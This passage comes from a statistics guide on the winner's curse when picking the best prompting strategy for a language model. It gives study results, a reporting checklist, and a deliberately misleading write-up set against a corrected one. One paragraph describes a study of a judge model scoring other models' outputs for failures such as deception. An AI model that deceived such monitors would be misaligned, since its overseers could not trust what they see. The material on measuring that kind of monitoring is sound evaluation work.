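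On math questions, with prompts from a random search, the highest score on the shortlist averaged 3.06 points above the study's reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.01. The reference value is for a user who picks a prompt at random according to SIREN's weights. Those weights are nearly equal, since a prompt that scores 5 points higher gets only about 5% more weight. Most of the 3.06 points therefore probably reflects how much better the best prompt was than an average one, rather than a winner's curse.

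Zhang and colleagues also compared each method's estimate with the result it was meant to predict on new data, and the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. The shortlist had at most ten prompts and the separate pool had more than 1,000 items, so the formula predicts a small winner's curse. A team that will deploy the top prompt should report an estimate for that prompt.

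In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how selection inflation varies with the number of strategies. Their strategies were different ways of asking a model called Jev whether another model's output shows a failure such as deception. They used two measures, both of which run from 0 to 1. AUROC is the chance that Jev gives a real failure a higher score than a harmless output, and F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. To calculate inflation, they split the items into two halves and found the strategy that scored best on the first half. They then subtracted that strategy's score on the second half from the best score any strategy got on the second half.

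| Strategies to choose from | Median AUROC inflation | Largest AUROC inflation | Median F1 inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.094 | 0.011 |
| 15 to 40 | 0.014 | 0.129 | 0.039 |

Median inflation was about three times as high in the larger pool, but that pool also contained different kinds of question, so size may not explain all of the increase. Inflation was largest on benchmarks with few items or few failures. Even small inflation can matter when the real gain is small. Questions tailored to each benchmark improved AUROC by a median of 0.006, but choosing and scoring them on the same items would have overstated their performance by 0.008.

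### What to report

The report should let a reader see what the team compared and check the conclusion. In the running example, suppose the team set δ at 5 points and planned a single analysis.

| What to state | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Meaning of "best" | Highest average accuracy on items like these |
| Smallest difference that matters (δ) | 5 points, chosen before the test |
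| Candidates (M), including discarded ones | 5 written, 5 tested, none discarded |
| Items (N) | 200, from independent sources |
| Samples per cell (K) | 4 |
| Tie rule | Random choice if strategies tie for the highest average |
| Paired variance (V) | 0.08 per item, for a standard error of 2.0 points |
| Stopping rule | Fixed sample, with no earlier analysis |
| Surviving set | A, B, C and D, with 95% confidence |
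| Corrected score of the winner | 63.0%, from an observed 64.0% |

M is the easiest entry to get wrong. If the team had tried 100 prompts on these items and written up only the best five, the top score could be 3.5 points too high instead of 1.6, and a reader who saw M = 5 could not tell. M should include prompts dropped after a quick look at the same items. If nobody kept a record, the team should say so and test the winner on new items.

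When pairs of candidates have different variances, the report should give the standard error for each important pair. Publishing the full table of scores is better still, because anyone can then repeat the paired tests. RULER can also be computed from the table alone, with no further model calls.

### The same result written up twice

A misleading account of the running example might read:

> Strategy A is the best way to prompt this model. In an evaluation of 4,000 answers, it had the highest accuracy, 64.0% (standard error 1.7 points), and beat the four alternatives by up to 8 points. Its lead over D was statistically significant (p = 0.046).

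Every number comes from the data, but the standard error of 1.7 is wrong because it treats A's 800 answers as separate items. The correct figure is 2.8. The paragraph gives A's lead over the weakest strategy but omits its 1.5-point lead over B, which has a p-value of 0.45. The team also chose to highlight the comparison with D after seeing the results, although D stays in the surviving set once the test allows for five strategies. The last sentence extends the claim to every possible prompt, but the team tested only five.

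A better paragraph takes more space:

> The team compared all five prompting strategies it had written to find the one with the highest average accuracy on questions like those in the test. Before the test, it chose 5 points as the smallest difference that matters and fixed the sample at 200 independent items, with four answers per item from each strategy. A random draw would have settled a tie for first place. Strategy A had the highest observed accuracy, 64.0%. Using an m-out-of-N bootstrap to correct for picking the highest of five scores lowers the estimate to 63.0%, with a standard error of about 2.8 points. A led B by 1.5 points, C by 3.0, D by 4.0 and E by 8.0, each with a paired standard error of 2.0 points (variance 0.08 per item). With 95% confidence, the best of the five is A, B, C or D, and A is within 2.8 points of it. The results do not show that A is more accurate than B, C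 or D. The team will use A because any loss of accuracy is likely to be smaller than 5 points and A costs no more than the others.

When an abstract or leaderboard has room for only one line, "A: 63.0% after correction (standard error 2.8 points), highest of 5 on 200 items, not separated from B, C or D" includes the facts a reader is most likely to need.
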